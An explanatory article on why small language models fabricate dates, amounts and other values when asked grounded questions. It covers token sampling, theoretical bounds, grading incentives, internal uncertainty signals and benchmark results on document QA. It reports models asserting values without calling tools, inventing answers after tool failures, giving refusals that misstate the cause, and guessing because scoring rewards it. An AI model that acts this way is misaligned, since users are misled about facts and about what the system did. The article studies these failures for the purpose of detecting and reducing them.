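# Fabricated answers from small language models: why invented dates, times and amounts look like correct ones, and what can detect them

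## What a fabricated answer to a grounded question is

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People now use these programs to get facts from their own records, such as when a bill is due, what time a meeting starts or how much an order came to. These are grounded questions, meaning that the answer should come from a supplied text, a record or the output of a software tool, and not from the model's memory of its training. Sometimes the model instead fabricates an answer, giving a specific date, time, amount, name or identifier that the source does not support. Calling an answer fabricated does not imply any intent to deceive.

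Small language models can usually run on the user's own laptop or phone, but there is no agreed size limit. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines them as models that fit on a common consumer device and respond fast enough for one user, and includes most models below ten billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 12 billion, which can extend to about 20. Oliveira (2026), in *Less Is More*, an account of building two such models into an Android word game, sets the limit at 3 billion. The smaller of those two models has 0.6 billion parameters and runs on a phone with 2 GB of memory, while the larger has 2.6 billion and needs 8 GB. Roughly ten billion is a workable ceiling, but models below it vary so much in size that a result for one may not hold for another.

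### One invoice, two answers

Suppose a supplier emails a customer that an invoice for 1,240.00 is due on 14 March. The customer gives the email to two small models and asks when the invoice is due. One replies, "The invoice is due on 14 March." The other replies, "The invoice is due on 12 March." The replies differ in one character, so a program that checked only the format would pass both. Oliveira lists this among the habits of small models, which can produce valid JSON (a structured format that other software reads) with wrong values.

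Now suppose the supplier left out the due date. "The invoice is due on 12 March" and "The invoice is due on 14 March" are then both invented. The right reply is an abstention (a reply that gives no value), such as "The email gives no due date."

Or suppose the email containing the date is in a mailbox, and the model has a search tool that would find it, but writes "12 March" without calling the tool. This is a tool-free answer, meaning one written without a lookup, either because no tool was available or because the model did not call it. A tool-free answer can be right by luck. If the model had guessed "14 March", the customer would have paid on time.

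### How the digit gets chosen

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model produces text one token at a time. The model takes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, then the software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

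How much of a date fits in one token depends on the model. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, found that the Qwen and Gemma families split dates into single digits, while Llama 3 uses groups of up to three. In a Qwen-style model, the two invoice answers are therefore identical up to "The invoice is due on 1", differ at the next token, "4" or "2", and can be identical again after it. The splitting itself is a poor explanation for a wrong date in an English email about next month's bill. *Date Fragments* found that heavy splitting was associated with accuracy drops of up to 10 points on uncommon dates, such as historical and future ones, but *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the link is much weaker in English, German and Chinese than in languages with little training text.

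The formula for the probabilities has one setting that matters here, the temperature *T*. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

Hydari and Iqbal work this out for four tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, that represent the possible actions of a customer-support program. The table shows their results rounded to whole percentages, with each token relabeled as a possible digit after the "1" in the due date.

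| Next digit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" (score 2.5) | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| "2" (score 1.35) | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| "5" (score 1.0) | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| "9" (score −1.0) | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

Sampling means drawing a token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1.0, one answer in five would come out as "12 March", although "4" has by far the best score. At 0.5 it would be about one in eleven. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so in practice most software simply takes the most probable token every time. (Even then, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a hosted service may vary slightly from run to run, because of how it batches requests and rounds numbers.)

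Setting the temperature to zero removes chance from the choice of digit, but it doesn't correct errors in the scores. The model writes the right digit only if that digit has the top score. If the scores of "4" and "2" were swapped, the model would write "12 March" every time.

Agreement is the share of repeated answers to one question that give the same value. With the scores in the table and a temperature of 1.0, ten requests would yield "14 March" about six times. Asking again can expose a scattered error, which is a wrong value that changes from one answer to the next. But it makes a stable error, which is a wrong value that the model repeats, look more trustworthy.

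### Four errors behind the same wrong date

"12 March" can reach the page in several ways, and they call for different repairs.

The model may misread a value that is present, for example by copying the date of issue, 12 March, when the email gives both that and the due date. Or it may invent a value that is absent, as in the email without a due date. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested separately how well models find facts that are present and how well they notice that facts are missing. Roig filled a database with made-up facts and generated documents from it, so that the correct answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions asked for facts that were in a document. Others asked about entities that appeared nowhere, or about optional fields that a particular document lacked, like the missing due date. Roig concludes that finding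 facts and noticing missing ones are distinct capabilities. Llama 3.1 70B, a large model, found about 90% of the facts that were present but made up answers to about half of the questions about missing ones.

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) makes a similar distinction for general-knowledge questions, using models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. The paper separates wrong answers to answerable questions from any answers to unanswerable ones. More careful reading might fix the first kind of failure, but it can't find a date that the supplier never wrote.

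A model may also answer without a lookup, in which case it never sees the source, even if the source is correct. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave thirteen models simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools and sorted their failures by cause. Gurram used separate codes for answers that asserted values although no tool had run, calls with the wrong parameters, and wrong values after a correct call. Telling these apart required the log as well as the final answer. The log also showed that the model was not always solely at fault. When a model's output contained both a tool request and a final answer, the software around it accepted the output and ended the session without running the request. Models with access to tools can give wrong answers in other set-ups too. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model that was free to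 use tools gave wrong answers to half of a set of questions it could not answer from memory.

In a related case, the model calls the tool but gets nothing usable back. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank balance returned as the garbled string "#Zx!!". It sorts the possible replies into four types, which also apply to a failed mailbox search. "The search returned an unreadable result" is an honest report. "It appears to be due on 12 March, though the result may be corrupted" is a hedged answer. A bare "12 March" is a fabrication. "I am not able to search email" is an unfaithful refusal, because the model can search email and the search failed for some other reason. The paper rightly counts this refusal as dishonest, along with the fabrication, because it gives the customer a false idea of what went wrong, even though it withholds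 the value.

Finally, the model may recall a wrong fact from training. Say the customer asks for the supplier's standard payment term, which the email footer gives as 60 days, and the model answers "30 days" because an old web page gave that figure. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, would call this a hallucination because the answer contradicts the supplied text, even though it agrees with the training data. If the customer had not supplied the email, the same answer would not be a hallucination by their definition. They give the example of a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games. They count that error as a failure of factuality, which means correctness about the world, and not as a hallucination.

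Bang and colleagues' scheme classifies most errors of this sort as either intrinsic hallucinations, which are inconsistent with the supplied text, or extrinsic ones, which are inconsistent with the training data. Even a true answer can be an intrinsic hallucination. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text. The invented due date is harder to classify because a due date for an email that gives none fits both categories. Bang and colleagues extend "intrinsic" to content that the input does not support, and they describe extrinsic content as something the input can neither support nor refute.

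For grounded questions, it is enough to use a simpler test, which is whether the response matches the evidence the model was supposed to use. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) finds this test in the earlier literature. By this test, all four errors leave the customer with an unsupported value, but researchers often use "fabrication" for only some of them. Roig counts answers about absent things, Gurram mainly counts claims made without a successful tool call, and Sethi and colleagues count values asserted after a failed call. Their rates measure different events, so they cannot be ranked together.

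### How accurate is accurate enough

The person who decides on a use for a model sets its reliability threshold, which is the accuracy that the use requires. A model that gets 95% of due dates right may be excellent as a search aid, because the customer will open the email anyway and notice the odd mistake. If the same model schedules payments for 1,000 invoices, about 50 will go out on the wrong day. If each payment also needs an amount and an account number, each with its own independent 5% risk of error, only about 86% of payments will be right in every field.

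Wagner's method sets the maximum tolerable error rates before testing, at 15% for answering unanswerable questions and 50% for wrong answers. The second limit would be far too high for a payments department, but setting limits before testing the model is sound.

A model's accuracy also varies with the task and the length of the input. In Roig's tests, one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's overall accuracy fell from 79% to 60% when the supplied documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. So a model that is above the threshold on a single email can fall below it on a year of correspondence.

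A model below its threshold may still be usable if it, or the software around it, withholds the doubtful answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The software withholds 30 answers, and 66 of the remaining 70 are correct. Coverage, the share of questions still answered, is 70%, and selective accuracy, the accuracy on that share, is about 94%. However, 14 of the 30 withheld answers were correct.

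All of this requires a signal that separates doubtful answers from good ones. Researchers usually grade such signals by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect signal would give 1.0.

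### What the evidence has to settle

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audit a model of about 3 billion parameters that ships on consumer devices. They worry about confident errors reaching a user who reads the model's output with no one else checking it. A confident error is an answer that is wrong, or that should not have been given at all, with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. They ask whether the user, or a developer with few resources, has any signal that distinguishes such errors from correct answers, and whether anyone can reduce the errors without access to the model's internals.

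Much of the confusion about fabricated answers comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether a reader can see the error in a single answer. The second is whether anyone can find it by other means, such as asking again, inspecting the model's probabilities and internal states, or checking the source. A reader cannot see the error in the invoice example, but only because the example makes the two sentences match. Whether real models' wrong answers look that much like their correct ones has to be measured. Even if they matched perfectly, other checks might still reveal the error. The customer who opens the email finds 14 March in seconds. If the email has no due date, the customer has to read all of it to be sure. If the model never searched the mailbox, there is no email on the screen to compare with, but the software's log will have no record of a search.

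## Theory: why a model writes a well-formed value it does not know

A language model learns the form of a date far more easily than any particular date. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each next token in a huge body of text. Countless sentences in that text have the words "due on" followed by a day and a month, so the model learns to write a day and a month there, but those sentences don't help it predict when a particular supplier's payment is due. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of fabrication on this contrast. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that doesn't know someone's birthday can only guess.

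### Writing a date one choice at a time

Suppose the customer asks when the invoice is due, and the model has neither the email nor a search result. An abstention such as "I cannot see the invoice" has a probability of 0.10, and ten dates share the other 0.90. The most likely date, 12 March, has 0.20, and the other nine average less than 0.08.

If the software samples at temperature 1.0, the model writes some date nine times in ten. At temperature zero it writes "12 March" every time, although no single date is likely. Even if the model's probabilities match how often each date is correct, 12 March is wrong four times in five.

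Writing token by token can make this worse. If each of the ten dates in the example instead had a probability of 0.09, the abstention, still at 0.10, would be the most probable complete reply. But the software picks one token at a time, and the opening words "The invoice is due on" have the combined probability of all ten dates, 0.90. At temperature zero the model therefore writes those words, and in this example only a date can follow them. A form with a required date field would remove even the small chance of an abstention.

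The finished sentence does not show the 0.20 or the 0.09. "The invoice is due on 12 March" would read the same if the model had copied the date from the email with a probability of 0.99.

When a model has no evidence for a date, its choice may depend partly on how common each date's tokens are. *Confidence regulation neurons in language models* describes neurons (small computing units inside a model) that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its overall frequency. If such neurons make common tokens more likely when other evidence is missing, the model's guesses will tend to be ordinary values, which readers are least likely to question.

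### Why judging and writing are linked

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead a model to invent dates even if every sentence in its training data were true. They compare writing text with judging whether a given text is valid, which should be easier, and show that a model that judges badly must also write errors.

They divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, *V*, and a set of errors, *E*. Then they imagine a test. Half of the items come from the same distribution as the training data, which is all valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, the item counts as judged valid, and otherwise as judged an error. The result is

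err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of test items that the model misjudges (the letters stand for "is it valid").
- |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors. When there are prompts, the fraction becomes the largest number of valid replies to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of wrong ones.
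- *δ* measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. *δ* is the gap between how often the model writes one of them and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from the errors that the model accepts as valid. Each possible error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, and the model accepts an error only if it would write that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is twice its share of the test. The model can also misjudge valid texts, rejecting them because it gives them low probabilities. If *δ* is small, the model still writes low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. There are few valid texts, and each of those rejected gets at most 1/|*E*|, so they account for only a little of that probability and the rest has to go to errors.

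A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model misjudges 10% of the test items and *δ* is 0.01, it answers wrongly at least 18% of the time (0.20 − 0.005 − 0.01).

This argument depends on *δ* being small. It should be small after pretraining, because if the model gave the high-probability texts too much or too little weight overall, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, and pretraining tends to make such improvements. But a badly calibrated model can escape the bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.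 The small models that people talk to have usually had further training, so the bound explains where their guessing comes from but doesn't prove that it must continue.

### Facts that appear once

For facts with no pattern, Kalai and colleagues get an estimate of the error rate just by counting. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. In their model of arbitrary facts, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

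err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E<sub>c</sub>*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here min|*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question *c*, and the other symbols are as before. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, so the singleton rate is 0.20. The second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated base model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong if the questions come up in the same proportions as in training. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term rises to 0.12 and the lower bound falls to under 8%. The paper's summary, that 20% singletons mean errors on at least 20% of birthday facts, is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

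Counting facts that the model has seen, even though it could have memorized them, helps estimate how many facts it has not seen. A birdwatcher whose notebook is full of species spotted only once should expect to see many new ones. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. When the next question is about a person whose birthday never appeared in the training text, a calibrated model still writes a date as often as that text would. Kalai's own birthday may be such a case, and one large model gave three different wrong dates for it.

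*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed revision of the paper, reports that follow-up experiments largely support the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. It also notes that capital cities appear often in training data and models rarely get them wrong. Most book and article titles should also appear several times, because authors publicize their work, yet models are notorious for inventing references. The revision attributes this to a poor model, meaning that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy.

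### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train the model to answer questions helpfully and not to state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests work against the second aim. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with a probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns whenever *p* is above zero. In the invoice example, "12 March" earns an average of 0.20 points.

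They propose to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, and to print the rule in the question. The average score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, and the revision has 3.) A model that is 80% sure gains by answering, since 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20. At 70% it loses the same amount, and at exactly 75% it breaks even. The guess of "12 March" now costs 2.2 points on average, so the model does better to abstain.

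Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The revision adds an experiment that tests four frontier models on 4,326 short factual questions. As a safeguard, the researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% in Gemini 3 Pro, so a team that measured only accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and adapted the safeguard to pick the better answer where wrong answers carried no penalty, it improved all four models' scores.

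That is good evidence that scoring can discourage a useful fix, but weaker evidence about why models invent things, and it comes from very large models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The supposed effect is indirect, through developers who keep the versions that score well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical."

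### When the answer is in the email

The singleton argument applies poorly to grounded questions. It relies on the assumption that nothing in the question determines the answer, which is true of a stranger's birthday. But if the customer pastes in an email with the words "due on 14 March", the model only has to copy the date. It can do this even though the invoice is new and its due date appeared nowhere in training, because copying is a regular pattern that a model can learn.

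A wrong date here is closer to what Kalai and colleagues call a poor-model error. Their example is the question of how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the prompt. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly. For errors like this, they replace err<sub>iiv</sub> in the bound with the lowest misjudgment rate that any setting of the model's parameters could reach. They work this out for a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It errs at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the pronoun that determines the answer is too far back. A small language model can use much more of the preceding text, but it has less capacity than a large one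 and so probably makes more errors of this kind. The bound does not give an error rate for a 3-billion-parameter model reading an invoice.

A model could learn the rule "If the text has no date, report that it has none," so the right reply about an email with no due date isn't arbitrary either. The theory therefore sets no minimum rate of invention for missing values. Under the theory, the rate depends on how well the model can judge that a date is unsupported, which only experiments can measure.

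An answer the model gives without searching is most like the birthday case, because the date is arbitrary and any guess is probably wrong. The singleton rate still can't be used to estimate how often these answers are wrong, because private invoices don't come from the distribution that the training data was sampled from. Unlike in the birthday example, the model can also call the search tool instead of guessing.

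The argument about grading carries over better. Kalai and colleagues point out that it also holds for models with search, since a guess still scores higher than an abstention whenever the search finds nothing conclusive. They assume that the grader gives every abstention zero, so the argument doesn't apply to Roig's questions about missing facts, where abstaining is the correct answer. A developer who used enough of these questions would reward models for noticing that a fact is missing.

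### Other explanations

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, blames a different part of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and developers then train the model to produce the kind of reply they preferred. DeVilling argues that the raters favor full, confident replies over hedges and refusals. A model with no access to shipping records will then write that a package should arrive in three to five business days, and a model with no calendar will write "The meeting is at 3 PM."

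This is compatible with the grading argument, since both describe rewards for specific answers, but the remedies differ. Kalai and colleagues would change how benchmarks are scored, whereas DeVilling would train raters to mark down unjustified claims. DeVilling also considers wording, which the bounds leave out. A model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right is perfectly calibrated, but if it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", the reader can't tell which 15 to doubt.

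*The Polite Liar* is a philosophical essay that relies on examples and other people's studies, and has no experiment that isolates the effect of human feedback. Feedback also can't be the whole cause of guessing if base models, which have had none, already guess. And developers do not always reward confidence. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) cites Google's report on its Gemma 2 models, which describes training data that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucinations.

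A more direct response to OpenAI's account is a forum post, *LLM Hallucinations*, which treats confident invention as a failure of policy rather than knowledge. The post reports an internal signal for uncertainty that scored 0.9 on its measure, in a model that behaved uncertainly only 57.5% of the time. It attributes the gap to a built-in bias toward confidence. Part of its evidence is that the signal for certainty scored 1.0, but a difference of 0.1 is weak evidence for a causal claim. Other sources better support the idea that a model can have an internal signal of uncertainty and still answer.

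### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Ferrando and colleagues ran the most relevant experiments inside small models. They studied Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break this list into a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of the directions correspond to something a person can name.

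The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They found some directions that were active for known entities but not unknown ones, and others that were active for unknown entities but not known ones, most clearly in the middle layers. For example, one direction was active for LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the made-up player Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine".

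To test whether these directions affect behavior, the researchers added them to the model's internal state while it answered. Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction lowered refusals only slightly across all the questions, but made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

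Part of the mechanism seems to be attention, the process by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. The components that fetch facts about a name attended less to it when the "unknown" direction was active. The directions came from base models, so the chat version's refusals probably build on a recognition signal that pretraining already created.

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post that extends this work, connects it with a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. That model refuses by default, and features for known entities suppress the refusal. This mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked about a less prominent author, it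 refused. Suppressing the "known" features strongly enough produced a refusal in the Karpathy case too.

The forum post has an even simpler example of a model recognizing a name without knowing the correct fact about it. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the steering still worked on that wrong fact.

An invoice from a national phone company also pairs a familiar name with an unknown date. If the same mechanism applies to invoices, a small model should be more likely to invent a due date for that company than for an obscure local supplier. Ferrando and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they asked models to recall facts from memory and supplied no documents.

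The researchers also asked the models "Are you sure you know" the player, film, city or song, with a yes or no answer. Gemma 2 2B leaned toward "yes" even for entities about which it had got every fact wrong. The model's internal state was more informative than such answers in a related test on another small chat model, Gemma 2B IT. The researchers left out the questions that the model refused and searched its internal state before it began to write for directions that differed between right and wrong answers. The best direction, used alone, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It is also active on phrases such as "platforms TBA" and "remains under investigation".

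## Tests on supplied documents: how often models invent values

The theory gives no minimum rate at which models invent values that are missing from a document, so researchers have to measure the rate. In March 2026 Roig published rates for 35 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. Nine of them have about 8 billion or fewer, so the results can be used to examine whether models below a certain size inevitably invent values.

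### How the test works

The documents imitate a property business's leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. An earlier paper, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026), explains how to make them. A program fills templates that vary in tone and layout with made-up facts from a database, without using a language model.

In the earlier paper's tests, about half of the questions can be answered from a single document, such as the monthly rent, or the length of a lease that gives only its start and end dates. Another 40% require several documents, such as the total rent from all of one landlord's leases. The rest are probes about something missing from the documents, such as a landlord who appears nowhere or the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The invented landlords' names come from the same pool as the real ones, so they look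 ordinary. The right reply to a probe is "Unknown" or "N/A", and Roig counts anything else as a fabrication.

Questions also specify the form of the answer, for example "Reply with only the number", so a correct rent and an invented one look alike. Roig writes that fabrications are indistinguishable from correct answers unless someone checks the source, but the scoring compares values with the database and doesn't measure how answers read. The study is therefore much better evidence of how often models invent values than of whether a reader could tell.

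For the March study, Roig tested all 35 models on inputs of 32,000 tokens, 26 of them also on 128,000, and 11 on 200,000. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). In the earlier paper, 32,000 tokens held 110 documents, so none of these rates was measured on an input as short as one email.

### Finding facts and inventing them

The table gives results at 32,000 tokens, with each model at the temperature that gave it the best overall accuracy. "Facts found" is the share of single-document questions that the model answered correctly. "Answers invented" is the share of probes where the model did not reply that the information was missing.

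| Model | Facts found | Answers invented |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3 4B 2507 | 88.2% | 25.9% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 47.4% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 53.0% |
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.9% |

The right-hand column is misleading on its own. Llama 3.2 1B invented fewer answers than Llama 3.1 70B, but it found only 15% of the facts. A program that always replied "Unknown" would never invent anything, but it would be useless. A low rate of invention is impressive only if the model also finds most of the facts, as GLM 4.5 does.

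GLM 4.5 invented answers least often of the 35 models. Even with the temperature chosen to minimize invention, only seven models invented answers to fewer than 10% of the probes, and none reached zero. The median model invented answers to about a quarter of them.

Suppose a customer asks 100 questions about a large folder of invoices, and the folder doesn't contain the answers to 20 of them. At the rates in the table, Qwen3 4B 2507 would invent answers to about 5 of those 20 and correctly report that the information is missing for about 15. It would answer about 71 of the other 80 correctly and fail on about 9. The published rates don't show how many of those 9 failures are wrong values and how many are needless refusals.

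Llama 3.2 3B would answer about 41 questions correctly and invent answers to about 8. The other 51 replies would include about 12 correct abstentions and about 39 failures on answerable questions.

The customer cares how often a value on the screen is right. For Qwen3 4B 2507, between 84% and 93% of the values shown are right, depending on whether its 9 unexplained failures are all wrong values or all refusals. For Llama 3.2 3B, the range is 47% to 84%, which is so wide because its unexplained failures are nearly as numerous as its correct answers.

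### Does size set a threshold?

Larger models are clearly better at finding facts. Within the Llama 3 family, the share of facts found rises from 15% at 1 billion parameters to 51% at 3 billion, 67% at 8 billion, 90% at 70 billion and 95% at 405 billion. The rate of invented answers does not fall steadily with size. In the same order, the five models invented answers to 47%, 42%, 40%, 53% and 27% of the probes.

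The two versions of Qwen3 4B are better evidence of this, since they have the same number of parameters. The later release, 2507, found only 8 percentage points more of the facts but invented answers less than half as often. Size can't explain that difference, which most likely comes from further training. Going from 4 to 32 billion parameters then helped very little. Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B invented answers to 27%, 22% and 21% of the probes.

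Roig concludes that a model's family predicts how often it invents values better than its size does, and suspects that the developers of the best families trained them specifically to resist doing so. This is a reasonable guess, but Roig bases it on the models' scores, without knowing how the developers trained them.

Size may still matter. None of the nine small models invented values on fewer than 25% of probes at any temperature, and the seven models that stayed below 10% were all far larger. One of those seven, Qwen3 Next, uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for any one token, but a computer still has to store all 80 billion. It is unclear whether this gap reflects a limit on small models or the way developers had trained them by late 2025.

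Several attempts to train small models to abstain suggest that whether a model does so depends largely on training. *OCC-RAG* (2026) describes models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on synthetic examples to answer only from the supplied text. In its tests, they outperformed baselines with up to 4 billion parameters. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model, after training that rewards suitable abstentions, matched or beat much larger models without that training on unanswerable questions. It also reports that the larger models did not improve steadily with size. Both papers are developers' accounts of their own models, so they are better evidence that small models can learn to abstain than of how well they would do on someone else's documents.

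Model family also affects how well models read supplied documents, at least at the smallest sizes. *RSAT* (2026) scores how faithfully models reason from tables. At about 1.5 billion parameters, a Qwen model scored 0.85 and a Llama model 0.48. At 3 billion, the scores were 0.95 and 0.74, and at 7 to 8 billion both models scored about 0.97. Any minimum size for this task would therefore depend on the model family.

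*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested requests for code, with no document supplied, but it helps explain why model size gives such mixed results. On requests that were impossible in theory, the hallucination rate fell steadily with size, from 84% in models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% in those of 80 billion or more. The gap between small and large models was much narrower when a request named a software package that sounded real but did not exist. Asking for a due date that is missing from a document is more like naming a made-up package, because nothing about the question looks wrong.

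*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave models of up to 7 billion parameters a passage guaranteed to contain the answer, and reports that they failed to extract it 85% to 100% of the time. It infers that the ability probably needs substantially more than 7 billion parameters. That is hard to reconcile with the result for Qwen3 4B 2507, which found 88% of the facts in a far longer input. In Roig's test, only Llama 3.2 1B did as badly, missing 85%. The results must depend heavily on the choice of models, questions and prompts, and the claim can't hold for small models in general.

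### Longer inputs

Accuracy fell as length increased for 25 of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss across all 26 was about 10 points. The rate of invention usually rose too, from 42% to 57% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 79% to 86% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny. Qwen3 4B 2507's rate was steadier, at 26%, 31% and 26% for the three lengths, but its overall accuracy dropped to 52% at the longest.

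Three small models appeared to improve at 128,000 tokens, where they invented fewer answers. The rate fell from 40% to 32% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 54% to 50% in Granite 4.0 H Micro, but their overall accuracy also fell, by 10 and 7 points, so they had not become better at reading the documents. In Llama 3.2 1B, the rate fell from 47% to 28% and overall accuracy rose slightly, to 29%. Replying "Unknown" more often would be enough to produce these results.

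GLM 4.6, a large model, deteriorated most as inputs grew longer. It invented answers to 7% of the probes at 32,000 tokens, 14% at 128,000 and 72% at 200,000. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models invented answers to at least 10% of the probes. A good result on short inputs is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on long ones, even if the model officially accepts them.

Length may not be the only cause, because a longer input also contains more leases and landlords, and so more values that could be mistaken for the missing one. Separating the two effects would require a different experiment that lengthens the input with unrelated text.

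### Temperature

Across the 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware in Roig's study, a temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54, but the lowest rate of invention in only 42. Roig takes this to mean that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, and challenges the advice, followed by many developers, to set the temperature to zero for factual answers.

That reading is too strong, because it compares zero with the best of three other settings. If temperature made no difference, zero would come first by chance in about a quarter of the combinations, but it came first in 47%. A developer who switched from zero to, say, 0.7 without testing would have no reason to expect fewer inventions.

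Temperature mostly had small effects on accuracy. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap between a model's accuracy at its best and worst temperatures was about 2 points, although Llama 3.2 3B varied by nearly 9.

Roig's better argument against temperature zero is that it makes models more likely to get stuck. If a model starts repeating itself and more repetition is the most probable continuation, the software keeps choosing it until it reaches the length limit. Such a loop is obvious to the reader, unlike an invented date. Llama 3.1 8B looped on 14% of questions at 128,000 tokens and temperature zero, but on 2% at temperature 1.0.

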